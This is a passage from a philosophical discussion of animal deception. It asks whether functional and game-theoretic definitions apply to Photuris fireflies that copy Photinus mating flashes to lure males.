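*Deception as mimicry* still accepts that game-theoretic models describe how deceptive signals evolve and can help to determine what a signal means. But the models usually contain only states, signals, acts and payoffs, with no representational states, so a definition built from these parts leaves out what is essential according to the article. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) also relies on function, and applies the same definition to animals, to people who deceive others and to people who deceive themselves.

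The emphasis on function raises another difficulty, because selection favours any flash that brings males to the predator, whatever happens inside them. One could therefore say that the flash's function is to attract males, not to mislead them. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* treats the arrival of food as a beneficial result and misleading as the function that produces it, much as a heart circulates blood by beating. But this assumes that males come because the flash misleads them, when they might come by reflex, without representing anything.

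Part of this can be tested, because the trait must copy a model. The female that Lloyd watched answered with the same delay as the local *Photinus* females. If males ignored her flash whenever the delay was wrong, this would show that she attracts them by giving a mate's signal. It is still unclear whether the light of the *Photuris lugubris* female imitates a mate's. If males come to a light that no *Photinus* female produces, much as moths come to a lamp, she is not copying a mate. Under the definition in *Deception as mimicry*, she would then be luring them without deceiving them.
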